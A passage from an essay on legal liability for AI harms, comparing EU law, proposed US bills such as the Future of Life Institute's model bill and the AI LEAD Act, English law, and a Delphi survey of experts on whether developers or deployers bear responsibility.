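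The EU AI Act comes closest to the clause that Newsom vetoed. It requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But models don't need the Commission's approval before release, and a recall achieves little once people have downloaded the weights. The Act also shows that a legislature can bind both builders and deployers. Article 5 bans practices such as certain kinds of social scoring by forbidding people to market the systems, put them into service or use them. None of those bans was written for weapons of mass destruction, but the same wording could cover them.

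Under the Product Liability Directive, too, someone else's free choice does not relieve the builder of liability. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that person. American gun law is nearly the opposite when a criminal act causes a gun to fire. Under the directive, a court can also presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that a defect was likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because the technology is too complex.

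But the victim can claim only if the product was defective. If the swarm in the invented case mistook a school for a fuel depot, its software would probably be defective. If it attacked a town exactly as the militia's commander intended, the firm could argue that the product had worked. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. An ordinary deployer is not liable under it, although someone who substantially modifies a product can be treated as its manufacturer, and national negligence laws still apply.

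### A model bill for developers' liability

The Future of Life Institute wants American law to go much further. In July 2026 it published a model bill that would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt deployers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), harm would be catastrophic if it reached any of these levels:

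- 100 deaths;
- serious injury to 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- $1 billion in property damage.

The bill would cover general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and were powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims could sue without proving a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying the model had acted on its own. That would close Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation, whether or not anyone deserved moral blame. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full sum from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to each one's contribution to the harm.

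The institute compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, for which American courts already impose strict liability. But courts generally apply that rule to the company that sets off or stores the explosives, not to the factory that made them. Because the rule mainly covers deployers and operators, it fits the developer of a closed model better than the developer of an open one.

Under the bill, a developer that openly releases a model's weights would be liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later deployment or altered version. The limit gives developers some certainty, and by then other people may have developed defences against what the model can do. But copies would still be usable after five years. If someone used one to kill hundreds of people in the sixth year after release, the victims would have no claim under the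 bill, even if the developer had foreseen such an attack. Universities would be exempt, but they might still lose access to open models if developers stopped publishing them.

Two features of the threshold would have odd effects. First, an attack that killed or injured seventy people in a town would fall below it, unless the attack also disabled critical infrastructure or did enough damage to property. The same attack would count under California's figure. Second, the institute would measure harm either per event or over any period of twelve months. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 unconnected deaths in a year, for example through bad medical advice. If courts added those deaths together, a bill about catastrophes would also cover many ordinary accidents.

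The exemption for deployers is limited, because the bill would leave the existing law of negligence in place. Victims could still sue an electricity company that ignored a developer's warnings. The bill would also cancel contracts that force other companies to cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute's reason is that developers use such contracts to push liability onto small companies that can barely test or fix the underlying model. This is a good reason to protect a start-up, but a poor one to protect a large bank or electricity company that understood the risk, could afford it and agreed to it.

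The bill's greatest weakness is that it does little about developers that couldn't pay a judgment against them. The institute's summary mentions civil penalties, class actions and a ban on forced arbitration, but no compulsory insurance. The bill also wouldn't prohibit any deployment, so it couldn't replace the clause that New York removed, though it would complement that clause.

### Bills that would protect developers or share the burden

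The New York legislature also has a bill, A8833, that would hold developers of certain models strictly liable, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*. In the US Senate, however, Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in 2025, which would shield a developer from civil claims over a system's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the system's design and limits, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly.

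That bargain resembles the doctor's case in De Chiara and colleagues' work, in which a builder that doesn't pay for harm invests in safety only if customers can see the result. The disclosures might show customers enough to encourage investment in preventing ordinary errors. They would do much less to encourage investment in preventing a rare failure that no published description had anticipated, and the strangers it harmed would not have read the description anyway. In any case, Lummis's protection concerns professional services to clients, which a militia's commander does not provide.

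In the same year, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed dividing liability between developers and deployers. Their AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for unsafe design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would also be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. This is better than Lummis's liability shield or a complete exemption for deployers, because it makes each party responsible for what it controls. It would still be hard to recover damages from a deployer who is anonymous or has no money.

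English law has no special liability rule for AI developers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI in July 2026. Its earlier consultation draft started from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person, so people or companies must be liable, and it relied heavily on ordinary principles such as negligence. The Future of Life Institute starts from the same premise but derives a different rule. Negligence is hard for a victim to prove when the evidence is inside the company, but it lets courts hold the developer, the deployer or both responsible without a legislature having to decide in advance which had more control.

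### What 272 experts thought

Experts on AI risk tend to place more responsibility on developers than on deployers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 of them from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi survey, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

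The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. They rated only the risks they knew about, except when choosing their top concerns. For each risk, they scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The groups included general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, users, and governments and other bodies that set rules. Responsibility combined how far a group ought to lead in addressing the risk, whether it had the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributed to the harm. Saeri and colleagues reported a consensus only if more than 60% of the experts chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it.

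Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments and regulators scored about as high. Deployers scored moderate to high for many risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, which are easier to influence than the millions of people who spread false information.

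On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 21% if companies and governments took no additional precautions, and at 12% if they took practical ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster could count. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

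In the responsibility ratings, experts gave a single score for what a group could do, what it should do and what it causes, so a high score doesn't show which of these they had in mind. The category of weapons and cyberattacks combined national weapons programmes with individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, though the right party to bind may differ between the two. Many of the experts became co-authors of the study. Its authors include Trout and Kierans, who had both already argued for holding developers liable, although the core team designed and analysed the study. An Australian bank, which is more likely to deploy AI than to build frontier models, paid for the work and reviewed the design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data.

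Saeri and colleagues asked experts who should address each risk, not who should go to prison or pay damages. The answers therefore support giving developers duties before they deploy a model, such as the duty New York removed. They give much less support to exempting deployers from liability, since the experts thought deployers had real responsibilities too. Saeri and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with developers and governments and have other groups add layers of protection. But they warn that competing developers have reasons to cut back on safety and to press governments for weaker rules, so competition could weaken both of the groups the experts trusted most with the problem.
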